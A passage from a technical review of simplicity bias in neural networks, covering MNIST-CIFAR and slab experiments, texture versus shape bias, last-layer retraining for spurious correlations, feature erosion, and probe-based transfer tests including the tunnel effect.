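| One linear and 49 5-slab coordinates | Linear | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| One 5-slab and 49 7-slab coordinates | 5-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-CIFAR, three versions | Digit | 0.50–0.54 | 1.00 |

The synthetic results hold for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. The theorem does not explain the result in the second row. In the theorem, the network relies on the linear coordinate because the slab has no linear correlation with the label. Neither 5-slabs nor 7-slabs have such a correlation, since their positive and negative regions are symmetric around zero, yet the networks still used only the 5-slab. The networks therefore prefer simpler features even when all the features are nonlinear.

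Adding more of the complex features did not change the outcome. With one simple coordinate and 249 complex ones, a network with 2,000 hidden units still relied only on the simple one. When the researchers removed the simple coordinate and kept the number of examples the same, networks learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, so the complex features were not too difficult to learn.

Adversarial perturbations give independent evidence of reliance on simple features. The researchers searched for one small perturbation that would fool a network on many images. For the DenseNet-121, 99.3% of the perturbation's $\ell_2$ budget was in the digit half. Altering the photograph would have done little to fool the network, because its output hardly depended on the photograph.

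Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, repeated the MNIST-CIFAR experiment with a four-layer fully connected network. Yunis swapped each digit for one from the opposite class instead of shuffling the digits, so a network that relied only on digits should get every answer wrong. The error rate rose to nearly 100%, while swapping the photographs had no effect. Other architectures show similar behaviour on other data. Paren describes 2026 work on transformers trained on functions of a few input bits, where the bias was so extreme that researchers could construct noisy datasets from which the transformers failed to learn.

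### A simple feature that makes mistakes

Shah and colleagues also trained networks on data that combined the noisy linear coordinate with 49 seven-slab coordinates. The linear coordinate alone allows 95% accuracy, while any one of the slab coordinates allows 100%.

The networks had one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 units. For each size, the researchers tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. Test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%, but fell to just under 50% when they shuffled the linear coordinate. Networks could learn the slabs from the same number of examples when the linear coordinate was absent.

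Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, higher than the 95% that the linear coordinate alone allows. The networks must therefore have memorised at least two-thirds of the training examples that the linear coordinate gets wrong. These examples produced a loss, and so a gradient, but the networks reduced that loss without learning a rule that worked on new examples. Simplicity bias here made the networks less accurate even on data from the training distribution.

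Combining several networks did not help either. In a version where the linear coordinate predicted the label correctly only 75% of the time, ensembles of up to ten networks remained at 75% accuracy because their members relied on the same coordinate and made the same mistakes. But when all the coordinates were 5-slabs, networks with different random starting weights learned different slabs, and combining ten of them raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Random variation between networks seems to lead them to different features when those features are equally simple, but not to harder ones.

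### Changes to training

Shah and colleagues varied most of the usual training choices on their synthetic data. They combined each of three optimisers, SGD, Adam and RMSProp (which, like Adam, adjusts the step size for each weight), with four activation functions. In every case, shuffling the simplest feature brought the AUC to within 0.005 of 0.5. Weight decay (which penalises large weights), dropout (which switches off random units during training) and initial weights ten times larger or smaller than usual made no difference.

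These results seem to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which networks trained with Adam learned more about handwritten digits than those trained with SGD, but the tasks were different. Changing the optimiser may affect how much a network relies on each of two similarly difficult features without making it learn a 7-slab when a linear coordinate is also available. When Yunis tried Muon on MNIST-CIFAR, the network did not learn to use the photographs, even though networks trained with Muon had earlier picked up a faint pixel sooner than those trained with SGD.

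Networks that started from weights already using the harder feature were a partial exception. Shah and colleagues trained a network on slabs alone, then mixed its weights with random ones and continued training on data that included a linear coordinate. The final network kept some reliance on the slabs if more than half of the mixture came from the trained network, and otherwise relied only on the linear coordinate. Even a network that started entirely from the trained weights also learned to use the linear coordinate. The researchers suggest that its loss was not quite zero at the start, so the gradient could still lead it to use the new feature.

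Yunis found another way to make networks use the photographs. After training a network, Yunis identified the three strongest input directions in each weight matrix, then trained a new network from scratch on the same data while keeping its weights out of those directions. Each later round excluded three more directions per matrix. In the first round, the two strongest directions in the first layer were digit detectors. In later rounds, swapping the photographs led to error rates above 70%, so the networks had come to depend on them, but only after the constraint had destroyed most of the usable signal in the digits. Their validation error was also higher. The method works much like removing the simple feature from the data.

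### Texture bias in ImageNet networks

Researchers can't shuffle the shape of a cat in a photograph while leaving its fur and colour unchanged, so they have had to use less exact tests on natural images. In the best-known test, reported in 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to make images with conflicting cues, such as the shape of a boat with the texture of a chair. People usually classified the images by shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet usually classified them by texture. Many researchers took this as simplicity bias in real photographs, with texture as the simple feature and shape as the harder one.

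More recent work has weakened this interpretation. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the "texture" in these images also included colours and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, which gave the texture class more of the image. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose the shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that people's judgements of the textures agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.29 compared with 0.73 for the shapes, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

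Tests with conflicting cues also measure preference, which can differ from reliance, since a network may follow texture when two cues disagree and still do well without it. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time in 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories. They disrupted global shape by cutting images into a 3-by-3 grid of patches and shuffling them, and local shape, such as the outline of an ear, by doing the same with a 6-by-6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained after each change. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions.

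| Viewer | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 depended most on local shape. It kept 79.5% of its accuracy when smoothing weakened texture, but 27.6% when shuffling disrupted local shape. A network that relied on texture as MNIST-CIFAR networks rely on digits would have failed on the smoothed images. However, shuffling removed more of the shape than smoothing removed of the texture. In the researchers' validation tests, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture by their measure, while shuffling a 6-by-6 grid left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between patches.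 These differences may explain some of the gap in accuracy.

The two ResNet-50s are a fairer comparison because they have the same architecture and were tested on the same altered images. Better augmentation, stronger regularisation and longer training more than doubled the accuracy that remained without local shape, whereas changes to the optimiser and regularisation had made no difference on the constructed datasets. Some of this gain may come from augmentations that resemble the test, such as covering parts of an image, so the result doesn't prove that the network learned more complex features.

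### Complexity and importance inside a ResNet-50

Texture and shape are also rough categories, and neither has a measure of complexity. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) instead looked for features inside a ResNet-50 with 78.9% accuracy on ImageNet. They extracted 10,000 features from the layer before the output, about five times as many as the layer has dimensions. Each feature is a direction, and non-negative combinations of these directions reconstruct the layer's activations.

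They then measured how early in the network a linear probe could read each feature. If $R^2_\ell$ is the fraction of the feature's variance that a probe on layer $\ell$ can predict, and the feature has a variance of 1, its complexity over $n$ layers is

$$K = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} R^2_\ell.$$

For example, a feature that probes can read with an $R^2$ of 0.9 at each of ten layers has a complexity of 0.1. If probes can read it only at the last layer, with the same $R^2$, its complexity is 0.91. The simplest features in the ResNet-50 included the colours of sky and grass, lines, and watermarks. The most complex included ears, whiskers and insect legs.

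Fel and colleagues measured each feature's importance by multiplying its value by its weight in a class score and averaging the size of the result. After the first of 90 passes through the data, importance had no clear relation to complexity. By the end of training, the most important features were mostly simple ones. Complex features also tended to become readable later, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between complexity and the time this took.

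This is the closest natural-image counterpart to the constructed experiments, but a feature's importance may also affect its complexity. Among the most important 1% of features, average complexity fell during training as the network began to compute them in earlier layers, so a feature can be simple by this measure because the network relies on it. The importance score is also an average, so it favours features that appear often, and grass may matter less than whiskers in images that contain both.

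When Fel and colleagues progressively removed the complex features, starting with the most complex, accuracy fell noticeably. Each feature contributed little, but together they mattered, unlike the photographs in MNIST-CIFAR. The study covers only one network. It also starts from features that the network already represents, so it cannot show which predictive properties of the images the network never learned.

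### Does the extreme result depend on artificial data?

The constructed datasets are unusual in that one very simple feature is enough to classify all or nearly all of the examples, which leaves little loss to push a network towards learning other features. The noisy linear experiment only partly addresses this objection, because its simple feature still misclassified just 5% of the examples, few enough for the networks to memorise most of them.

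With natural photographs, using only the simplest cue leaves far more errors. Burgert and colleagues also suppressed two cues at once. Networks did best with only shape, worse with only texture, and almost completely failed with only colour. A strict preference for the easiest cue to extract would favour colour, which is available directly from the pixels, but a network that used only colour would still have a high loss, so training would continue to change its weights.

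The training data also affect which features a network uses. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch with the same basic recipe on medical images and on aerial and satellite images. The medical networks relied more on colour than networks trained on ordinary photographs did, and the aerial and satellite networks relied more on texture, which makes sense for classes such as fields and residential areas. A fixed ranking of features by simplicity would not predict these differences without also considering how well each feature predicts the labels.

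The gradual switches that Marty and colleagues observed show that, even in a constructed dataset, networks can rely only partly on a simple feature if it makes enough mistakes. Reliance is therefore a matter of degree. The networks of Shah and colleagues relied exclusively on the simple feature because it was much easier to learn and almost always right.

Text classifiers show that the effect does not depend on the artificial appearance of the images. A language model fine-tuned to separate Spanish code from English prose learned to distinguish Spanish from English rather than code from prose. In that 2026 study of 37 text features, researchers gave each feature a single strength score. The scores correctly predicted which of two perfectly correlated features the model would follow in 92% of pairs.

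Evidence from natural images supports a weaker claim than evidence from MNIST-CIFAR does. Networks tend to learn simple features earlier and give them more weight, but they also learn harder features when the simple ones leave many errors. A network could still rely exclusively on a simple feature for part of a natural dataset. Yunis gives the familiar example of networks that recognise cows by the grass behind them. If every cow in the training images stands on grass, and few other animals do, grass predicts that class much as the digit does in MNIST-CIFAR, even if no single feature could classify the rest of the dataset.

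## Are harder features missing from the network, or present but unused?

Shuffling a feature shows whether a network's output depends on it, but not whether the network has learned it. Suppose two networks classify MNIST-CIFAR images by the digit alone. In the first, one direction in the representation $h$ separates automobiles from trucks, but the last layer gives that direction no weight, while in the second, no direction separates them. Shuffling the photographs changes neither network's accuracy, so the tests of Shah and colleagues give the same result for both.

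The difference matters when reusing a network. A new linear classifier fitted to the first network's representation could tell automobiles from trucks, while one fitted to the second would do no better than chance. If harder features are usually present but unused, the problem is in the last layer, which a transfer test replaces anyway. If they are missing, the earlier layers have to change.

A linear probe can test whether a harder feature is missing from the network or present but unused, with two precautions. The probe must be trained on images in which the simple feature doesn't predict the label; otherwise it will use the simple feature too. Its score must also be compared with a baseline, because a network can contain information it didn't learn in training. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) reports perfect decoding of an object's colour from the last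 convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image network.

### Retraining the last layer

The main evidence that harder features are present comes from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). One of its datasets, Waterbirds, shows birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, and the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The background is therefore a spurious feature that gives the right answer for 95% of the training images.

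Average accuracy can be high even when a network relies on the background, so the researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background. A network that used only the background would score 0% on this measure. The researchers' method has four steps.

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the unbalanced training set.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
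3. Take held-out images with equal numbers from each group, so that the background no longer predicts the bird, and fit a new linear classifier to their representations. A penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful entries to zero.
4. Repeat step 3 on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

On Waterbirds, step 3 uses only about 500 images. The other datasets are CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1% of the training photographs show blond men. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" suggest that two sentences contradict each other. In CivilComments, mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are associated with toxic comments. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The comparison method, Group DRO, trains the whole network to reduce the loss on whichever group is doing worst.

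| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

Retraining one layer did about as well as group DRO, which requires a group label for every training example. Average accuracy fell somewhat (on Waterbirds, from 98.1% to 94.2%), because the background helps on images distributed like the training set.

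Group DRO might still have learned better features. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by retraining the last layer of both kinds of network. On Waterbirds, the ordinary network rose from 68.8% to 91.1%, while the group DRO network went from 90.6% to 90.0%. They repeated the comparison on six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays. After retraining, no specialised method was more than one or two points ahead of ordinary training, so these methods had mostly changed how the last layer weighted features that ordinary training also produces.

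Most of the gain from last-layer retraining comes from better-balanced held-out data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority examples in the training and held-out sets. Retraining helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. They had first suspected that neural collapse played a role. In this state, all training examples of a class have nearly the same last-layer representation. They saw no strong sign of it on four datasets, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps.

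### Where the recovered features came from

These networks started from pretrained weights. The image networks had trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so the features that retraining recovered may come from ImageNet rather than the biased training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by leaving out each stage in turn.

| Training before the last layer is refitted | Waterbirds | CelebA |
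|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the biased dataset | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| ImageNet only | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| The biased dataset only | 53.9 | 85.0 |

On Waterbirds, nearly all of the recovered accuracy came from ImageNet pretraining. Without it, worst-group accuracy was barely above the 50% expected from guessing, although the training set of 4,795 images may be too small for a network to learn to recognize birds. CelebA is better evidence. Retraining raised the worst-group accuracy of a network trained only on CelebA from 39.8% to 85.0%. The network had therefore learned much more about hair than its original predictions showed.

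Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small ResNets from random weights on images with a handwritten zero or one in the top half. The bottom half contained another digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle, and always determined the label. The top digit agreed with the label in 100%, 99% or 95% of training images. The researchers then fitted a linear classifier to the frozen representation, using balanced data, to test how accurately the bottom half could be classified. As a control, they did the same with a network trained only on the top digits.

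| Bottom half | Digit 100% predictive | 99% | 95% | Control | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 92.5 | 100 |
| Coat or dress | 90 | 94 | 95 | 92.1 | 97 |
| Automobile or truck | 62 | 81 | 90 | 61.4 | 90 |

The control shows that accuracy in the first column can overstate what a network learned from the bottom half of the image. When the top digit always matched the label, a classifier could identify vehicles from the network's representation with 62% accuracy, but it did as well using a network that had never seen a vehicle. The 90% accuracy for clothing likewise reflects how easy it is to tell a coat from a dress using features learned for digits. Only the network trained with sevens and nines had clearly learned something from the bottom half, and those digits are about as simple as the zeros and ones above them.

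Kirichenko and colleagues say that their results don't contradict those of Shah and colleagues, but that the networks represent information about the complex feature even here. For vehicles, the control suggests that training on the photographs added almost no such information. But accuracy rose to 81% when 1% of the images contradicted the digit, and it matched the best possible accuracy when 5% did.

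Retraining only the last layer also has a limited effect on a large ImageNet network. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with a ResNet-50, using images whose textures had been replaced by style transfer. On pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the network went from classifying 21.4% by shape to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the altered images raised this to 81.4%. The original network evidently had some unused information about shape, but much less than a network can learn.

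### Features that training weakens

Hermann and Lampinen compared how well a probe could decode features from networks before and after training. They generated images of objects that varied in shape, texture and colour, and trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks from random weights to classify the objects by one of these features. Before training, colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Training made the target feature easier to decode and the other two harder, though both stayed above chance.

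In a second experiment, two features each predicted the label perfectly. When these were colour and shape, colour could be decoded almost perfectly from the trained AlexNet's representation, but shape much less accurately. From some layers, shape was harder to decode than before training, even though it predicted every label. When the features were shape and texture, the network favoured shape, and texture became harder to decode in the same way. In both cases, the network favoured the feature that was easier to decode from an untrained network with random weights.

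They found a more complete loss of the hard feature in a five-layer network trained on strings of 32 bits. The easy feature was linear, and the hard one was a parity that agreed with the label 90% of the time. The network preferred the easy feature even when it agreed with the label only 80% of the time. A probe could decode the hard feature reliably only in networks that used it, and nonlinear decoders did little better. Yet the value of a single input bit remained decodable with about 80% accuracy. The network had kept some information about the input bits but had not combined it into the parity, so no last layer could have recovered the parity.

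A feature can also be fully learned and still occupy little of the representation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, removed the competition between features by training networks to report each one through a separate output. In the simplest case, the easy feature was the value of one input bit and the hard feature was the parity of four others. The network learned both perfectly. The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the representation each feature $f$ explained:

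$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|W f - h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h\|^2},$$

where $h$ has its mean subtracted and $W$ is the best linear map from the feature's value to the representation. A probe does the reverse, predicting the feature from the representation, and the two can give very different results. Suppose $h$ has two entries, $3a$ and $0.3b$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent and each is 1 or −1. A probe can read both perfectly, but $a$ explains 99% of the variance and $b$ explains 1%.

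The easy feature explained far more of the variance in the network than the hard one, and its share kept growing long after the network had fully learned it. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap disappeared only when the researchers also counted the variance explained by every pattern of the four bits whose parity defines the hard feature. This suggests that a hard feature explains less variance partly because a network can compute it in many different ways.

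This imbalance affects any classifier later trained on the representation. In the example above, a linear classifier starting from zero weights changes its weight on the first entry ten times faster than its weight on the second. Since the first entry is also ten times larger, the contribution of $a$ to the score initially grows 100 times faster. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed the effect by training new classifiers to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. The classifier in a transfer test could therefore underuse a hard feature that the source network had learned perfectly.

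Easy features do not always dominate. In ResNets trained to identify the colour, texture and shape of a single object, shape took up the most variance, although the networks learned it last. Convolutional networks without the ResNet's shortcut connections favoured colour.

### Label coupling

In most of these experiments, the simple feature either determines the answer or competes with a harder one. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) built a version of MNIST-CIFAR in which a network needs both features. The labels are four CIFAR-10 classes. In training, automobiles and cats always appear with the digit 1, and trucks and dogs with the digit 2. The digit narrows the answer to two classes, and the network has to use the photograph to choose between them.

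The network therefore has to distinguish vehicles from animals, but not automobiles from trucks or cats from dogs, because it can always use the digit for that. Du trained a ResNet-18 on these images and tested it on every combination of digit and photograph. The network classified 99% of the dogs shown with a 1 as cats. Its accuracy was 49.24%, about what it would get by relying on the digit to tell automobiles from trucks and cats from dogs, but it confused vehicles with animals only about 3% of the time.

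| Network | Correct class (%) | Correct category, vehicle or animal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on coupled images | 49.24 | 96.83 |
| Same network, last layer retrained | 68.12 | 97.55 |
| Trained on CIFAR-10 images | 87.75 | 98.30 |

Retraining the last layer on data without the coupling recovered only part of the lost accuracy. When the retrained network got the category right, it chose the correct class about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 89% for the network trained on ordinary images. Its accuracy above chance was therefore about half that of the ordinary network. Some of that may come from features the network learned for telling vehicles from animals, since Du did not run a control like the digit-only network. Du suggests that the intermediate layers had lost the rest of the information.

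### Feature erosion

The previous experiments included the simple feature while the networks were still learning. Masarczyk, Trzciński and Ostaszewski (2023), in *On consequences of finetuning on data with highly discriminative features*, added it afterwards. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 until the networks classified every training image correctly. Then they placed a small square, whose colour indicated the class, in the same position on every image and trained for another 160 passes through the data.

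The photographs still contained everything the networks had learned to use, but accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images fell to chance, or 10%. Accuracy also fell sharply for networks pretrained on ImageNet after further training on ten classes marked with squares. The researchers call this feature erosion.

The fall in accuracy does not by itself show that the features had gone. Removing the square gives the last layer an input unlike any it saw in the second stage, and it may fail even if the older features survive. Three other measurements point to real damage:

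- The representations of unmarked images before and after the second stage had little in common, even in early layers.
- The representation in each layer collapsed into far fewer dimensions.
- When the researchers went back to ordinary CIFAR-10, the network learned more slowly than one starting from random weights and did not catch up within the same training time.

If the network had kept its features and only stopped using them, it should have relearned the task quickly. Masarczyk and colleagues also fitted linear probes, but these measured how well the marked images could be classified from each layer's features, so they don't show how much of the original knowledge a new last layer could have recovered. In another experiment, only some of the images had squares, so the network still had to use the photographs themselves to classify the rest. Even a modest share of marked images caused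 some forgetting, and a larger share caused more.

*Freeze then Train* (2022) uses theory and experiments to identify when this kind of harm occurs. It concludes that ordinary training improves the core features, the ones that determine the label, only when they are much less noisy than the spurious ones. If the core features are noisier, training leaves the network with worse features than it had after pretraining. For example, a coloured square that always matches the class is a spurious feature with no noise, whereas the content of a photograph is sometimes ambiguous.

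### Examples that contradict the simple feature

Much of the disagreement disappears once the experiments are sorted by how often the simple feature is wrong. If it is right for a fraction $p$ of the training examples, a network that uses only this feature can reduce its average cross-entropy loss to

$$-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

The remaining loss is 0.20 when $p$ is 95%, 0.056 when $p$ is 99%, and zero when $p$ is 100%. At 100%, a harder feature can't reduce the loss any further, as in the compression account of Marty and colleagues. This fits the results for vehicles, where a probe's accuracy rose from 62% to 81% to 90% as the digit became less reliable.

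Results from networks trained without minority groups seem to contradict this. Kirichenko and colleagues removed these groups before training the features, and retraining the last layer still raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the background then predicts every label, but the network had already learned bird features from ImageNet. On CelebA, gender still doesn't predict every label without the blond men, because the training set contains about 72,000 non-blond women and 23,000 blond women. The network has to learn hair features to tell these women apart, and a retrained last layer can use those features to classify men.

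Du's network shows the same pattern within a single dataset. It learned to distinguish vehicles from animals because it couldn't do so from the digit alone, and learned much less about the distinctions it could always make from the digit.

The difficulty of the feature also matters. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network on digits whose colour indicated their class. When the colour always matched the class, worst-group accuracy was 0%, but retraining the last layer raised it to 77.3%. When the colour matched 95% of the time, retraining raised it to 91.6%, close to the 94.5% of a network trained without the correlation. Digits can be recognised even from crude features, as the controls with sevens and nines showed, so missing the harder features reduced accuracy less than it did with vehicles.

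Training examples that contradict an easy feature do not guarantee that a network will learn the harder one. Hermann and Lampinen's network failed to learn the parity, which would have corrected many of the easy feature's errors, but it had only 256 training examples. Shah and colleagues' networks memorised most of the exceptions to a 95% accurate linear feature instead of learning the slabs. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for XOR, the parity of two bits. A two-layer network trained with SGD can normally learn XOR from a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than the number of input dimensions, but that many examples are no longer enough when a linear spurious feature is also present.

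With enough data, a network can learn the harder feature and still keep the simple one. In networks trained on parities, *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that separate groups of neurons computed the simple, spurious feature and the harder, core feature. When the spurious correlation was weak, the weights on the spurious neurons shrank as the network learned the core feature. When the correlation was strong, those weights remained. Retraining the last layer then improved worst-group accuracy by sharply reducing the spurious neurons' weights relative to those of the core neurons.

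## What does transfer from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 measure?

To test whether a network has learned a harder feature, an experimenter needs images labelled by that feature. Kirichenko and colleagues had such labels because they assembled their images from two halves. Nobody has a list of the features in CIFAR-10 photographs, so researchers use the labels of another dataset instead. If a linear classifier can sort CIFAR-100 images into their classes using only the representation from a network trained on CIFAR-10, that representation must contain features that separate those classes.

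### The procedure

In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues apply this test to a ResNet-18 and a VGG-11, which is a plain stack of convolutional layers. Both networks have a representation with 512 entries. The test has five steps.

1. Train the network on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
2. Discard the ten-class output layer and freeze all the other weights.
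3. Pass the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images through the network and record the 512 numbers it computes for each.
4. Fit a linear classifier with 100 outputs to these numbers. It has 512 weights and a bias for each class, or 51,300 parameters. Chou and colleagues use Adam with a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and decays. They train for at most 50 passes through the data and stop sooner if the validation loss stays above its lowest value for more than three passes.
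5. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images.

The reasoning is that a network that has learned only what separates ten classes should do poorly on a hundred. In the extreme case, the network would map every image, including unfamiliar ones, to one of ten points. A classifier using those points could give only ten different answers. Each CIFAR-100 class has 100 test images, so at most 1,000 of the 10,000 answers, or 10%, could be right.

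The standard CIFAR-10 network of Shafahi and colleagues reached 49.7% on CIFAR-100, so its representation contained far more than the ten labels. Some of that information may not come from training, since even a network with random weights preserves a good deal of information about an image. A low score is also ambiguous, because the network may never have computed the features that CIFAR-100 needs, may have computed them and lost them in later layers, or may hold them in a form that a linear classifier can't use.

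### Baselines

A network's score before training is a better baseline for judging what it has learned than random guessing, which scores 1% on CIFAR-100. Untrained networks can score far above chance. In *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (2022), a linear classifier using 4,096 features from untrained ResNet-18s reached 10.3% on ImageNet, where chance is 0.1%. A linear classifier on the raw pixels reached 3.4%, although it had about 37 times as many inputs.

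The untrained baseline can be very high on CIFAR-10. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports 74.8% accuracy for a three-layer network with random filters, compared with 89.3% for one with learned filters. The random network achieved about 80% of the learned network's improvement over guessing. The comparison somewhat favors the random network, because its first two layers had 2,048 filters each and the experimenters also trained a scale and a bias after each layer.

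Other untrained networks do worse. *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks* (2018) cites an earlier figure of 53.2% on CIFAR-10, and its own random ResNet-18 and DenseNet-40, with only the last layer trained, scored even lower. An experimenter therefore has to measure the baseline on CIFAR-100 with the same architecture, layer and probe, rather than take it from another paper.

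The natural upper reference point is the accuracy of a network of the same architecture trained on CIFAR-100 from the start, but this also varies. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (Harun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracies from 60.9% to 76.2% for four versions of VGG, depending on the version and on whether training used random crops and flips. None of these figures is an upper limit, because networks pretrained on much larger datasets can do better.

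If $u$ is the untrained network's score, $s$ the score after CIFAR-10 training and $c$ the score of the network trained on CIFAR-100, the share of the gap that CIFAR-10 training closes is

$$\frac{s-u}{c-u}.$$

The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Network | Untrained, $u$ (%) | Trained on CIFAR-10, $s$ (%) | Trained on CIFAR-100, $c$ (%) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 15 | 45 | 75 | 50% |
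| Wide | 27 | 48 | 75 | 44% |

The wide network has the higher score, but CIFAR-10 training added only 21 points to it, compared with 30 for the narrow one. The wide network is the better choice for classification accuracy, but the last column is the better measure of how much a network learns about CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 training. The share of the gap closed also depends on how well the comparison network was trained. If a poorer training recipe had brought the narrow comparison network to only 65% on CIFAR-100, the same probe score would close 60% of the gap.

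### More feature learning, less transfer

Chou and colleagues used the test to compare networks trained in regimes ranging from lazy, in which the weights hardly move, to rich. To vary the richness, they multiplied the network's output by a constant $\beta$ and divided the loss by $\beta^2$. When $\beta$ is large, a tiny change in the weights changes the output enough to fit the labels, so the features stay close to random. The researchers used $1/\beta$ as their measure of richness and trained five networks at each setting.

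Richer training improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with corruptions such as noise, fog and blur. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 also rose until $1/\beta$ reached about 0.1, but it fell sharply when $1/\beta$ was around 1. The output is not rescaled at that value, so the fall may occur under fairly ordinary conditions. However, the training differed from usual practice by using a squared-error loss and subtracting the network's initial output.

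Testing on harder images of the same ten classes, such as those in CIFAR-10C, would not have revealed this loss. The loss fits the idea that a network can specialise too much in its source labels. But the lost features may have been irrelevant to CIFAR-10, so the loss doesn't show that the network neglected harder features of that dataset.

To describe how the representation changed, Chou and colleagues treated the images of each class as a cloud of points. A cloud's radius $R$ is its spread relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and its dimension $D$ is roughly the number of directions in which it spreads. These determine the capacity, which is approximately the number of classes that a linear classifier can separate per dimension of the representation:

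$$\alpha \approx \frac{1 + R^{-2}}{D}.$$

For example, clouds with radius 1 and dimension 20 have a capacity of 0.1. Doubling the radius lowers the capacity to 0.0625, and so does raising the dimension to 32 while keeping the radius at 1.

As CIFAR-100 accuracy fell in the VGG-11, the clouds of CIFAR-100 images grew in radius, and the directions in which one class varied became more aligned with the centres of other classes. In the ResNet-18, the clouds spread over more dimensions instead, so the two architectures evidently lost accuracy in different ways. Capacity closely followed probe accuracy, as expected, since both measure how well a linear classifier can separate the classes. The geometry also describes how the classes came to overlap, but it doesn't identify the image properties that the networks stopped representing.

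### The tunnel effect

All of these results come from the last layer before the output, and an earlier layer can give a very different score. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) attached linear probes to every layer of networks trained on CIFAR-10. In a VGG-19, a probe on the seventh layer reached at least 98% of the network's final CIFAR-10 accuracy. The researchers call the layers up to this point the extractor and the rest the tunnel.

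They then fitted probes to ten randomly chosen classes of CIFAR-100. Accuracy was usually highest at the last layer before the tunnel and declined inside it. Over the same layers, the numerical rank of the representation fell to about ten, the number of CIFAR-10 classes. This rank counts the directions with more than a thousandth of the largest variance. In a ResNet-34, the tunnel began later, at about the 20th layer, and the decline was less regular.

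Differences in layer width can't explain the whole effect. Wider layers give a probe more inputs, which could raise its accuracy, but fully connected networks with 1,024 units in every hidden layer showed the same decline. The effect didn't depend on using ten CIFAR-100 classes either, since probes for smaller and larger sets of classes also lost accuracy in the tunnel. The rank of the VGG-19's deeper layers collapsed within the first 75 training steps, so prolonged training wasn't necessary.

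Because of the tunnel effect, a network may compute features that help with CIFAR-100 and then compress them away in later layers, so a poor last-layer score doesn't show that it never learned them. Higher accuracy at an earlier layer doesn't prove that CIFAR-10 training created the features there, however, because an untrained network might also score well at that layer. The baseline therefore has to be an untrained network measured at the same depth.

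### Later tests of the tunnel effect

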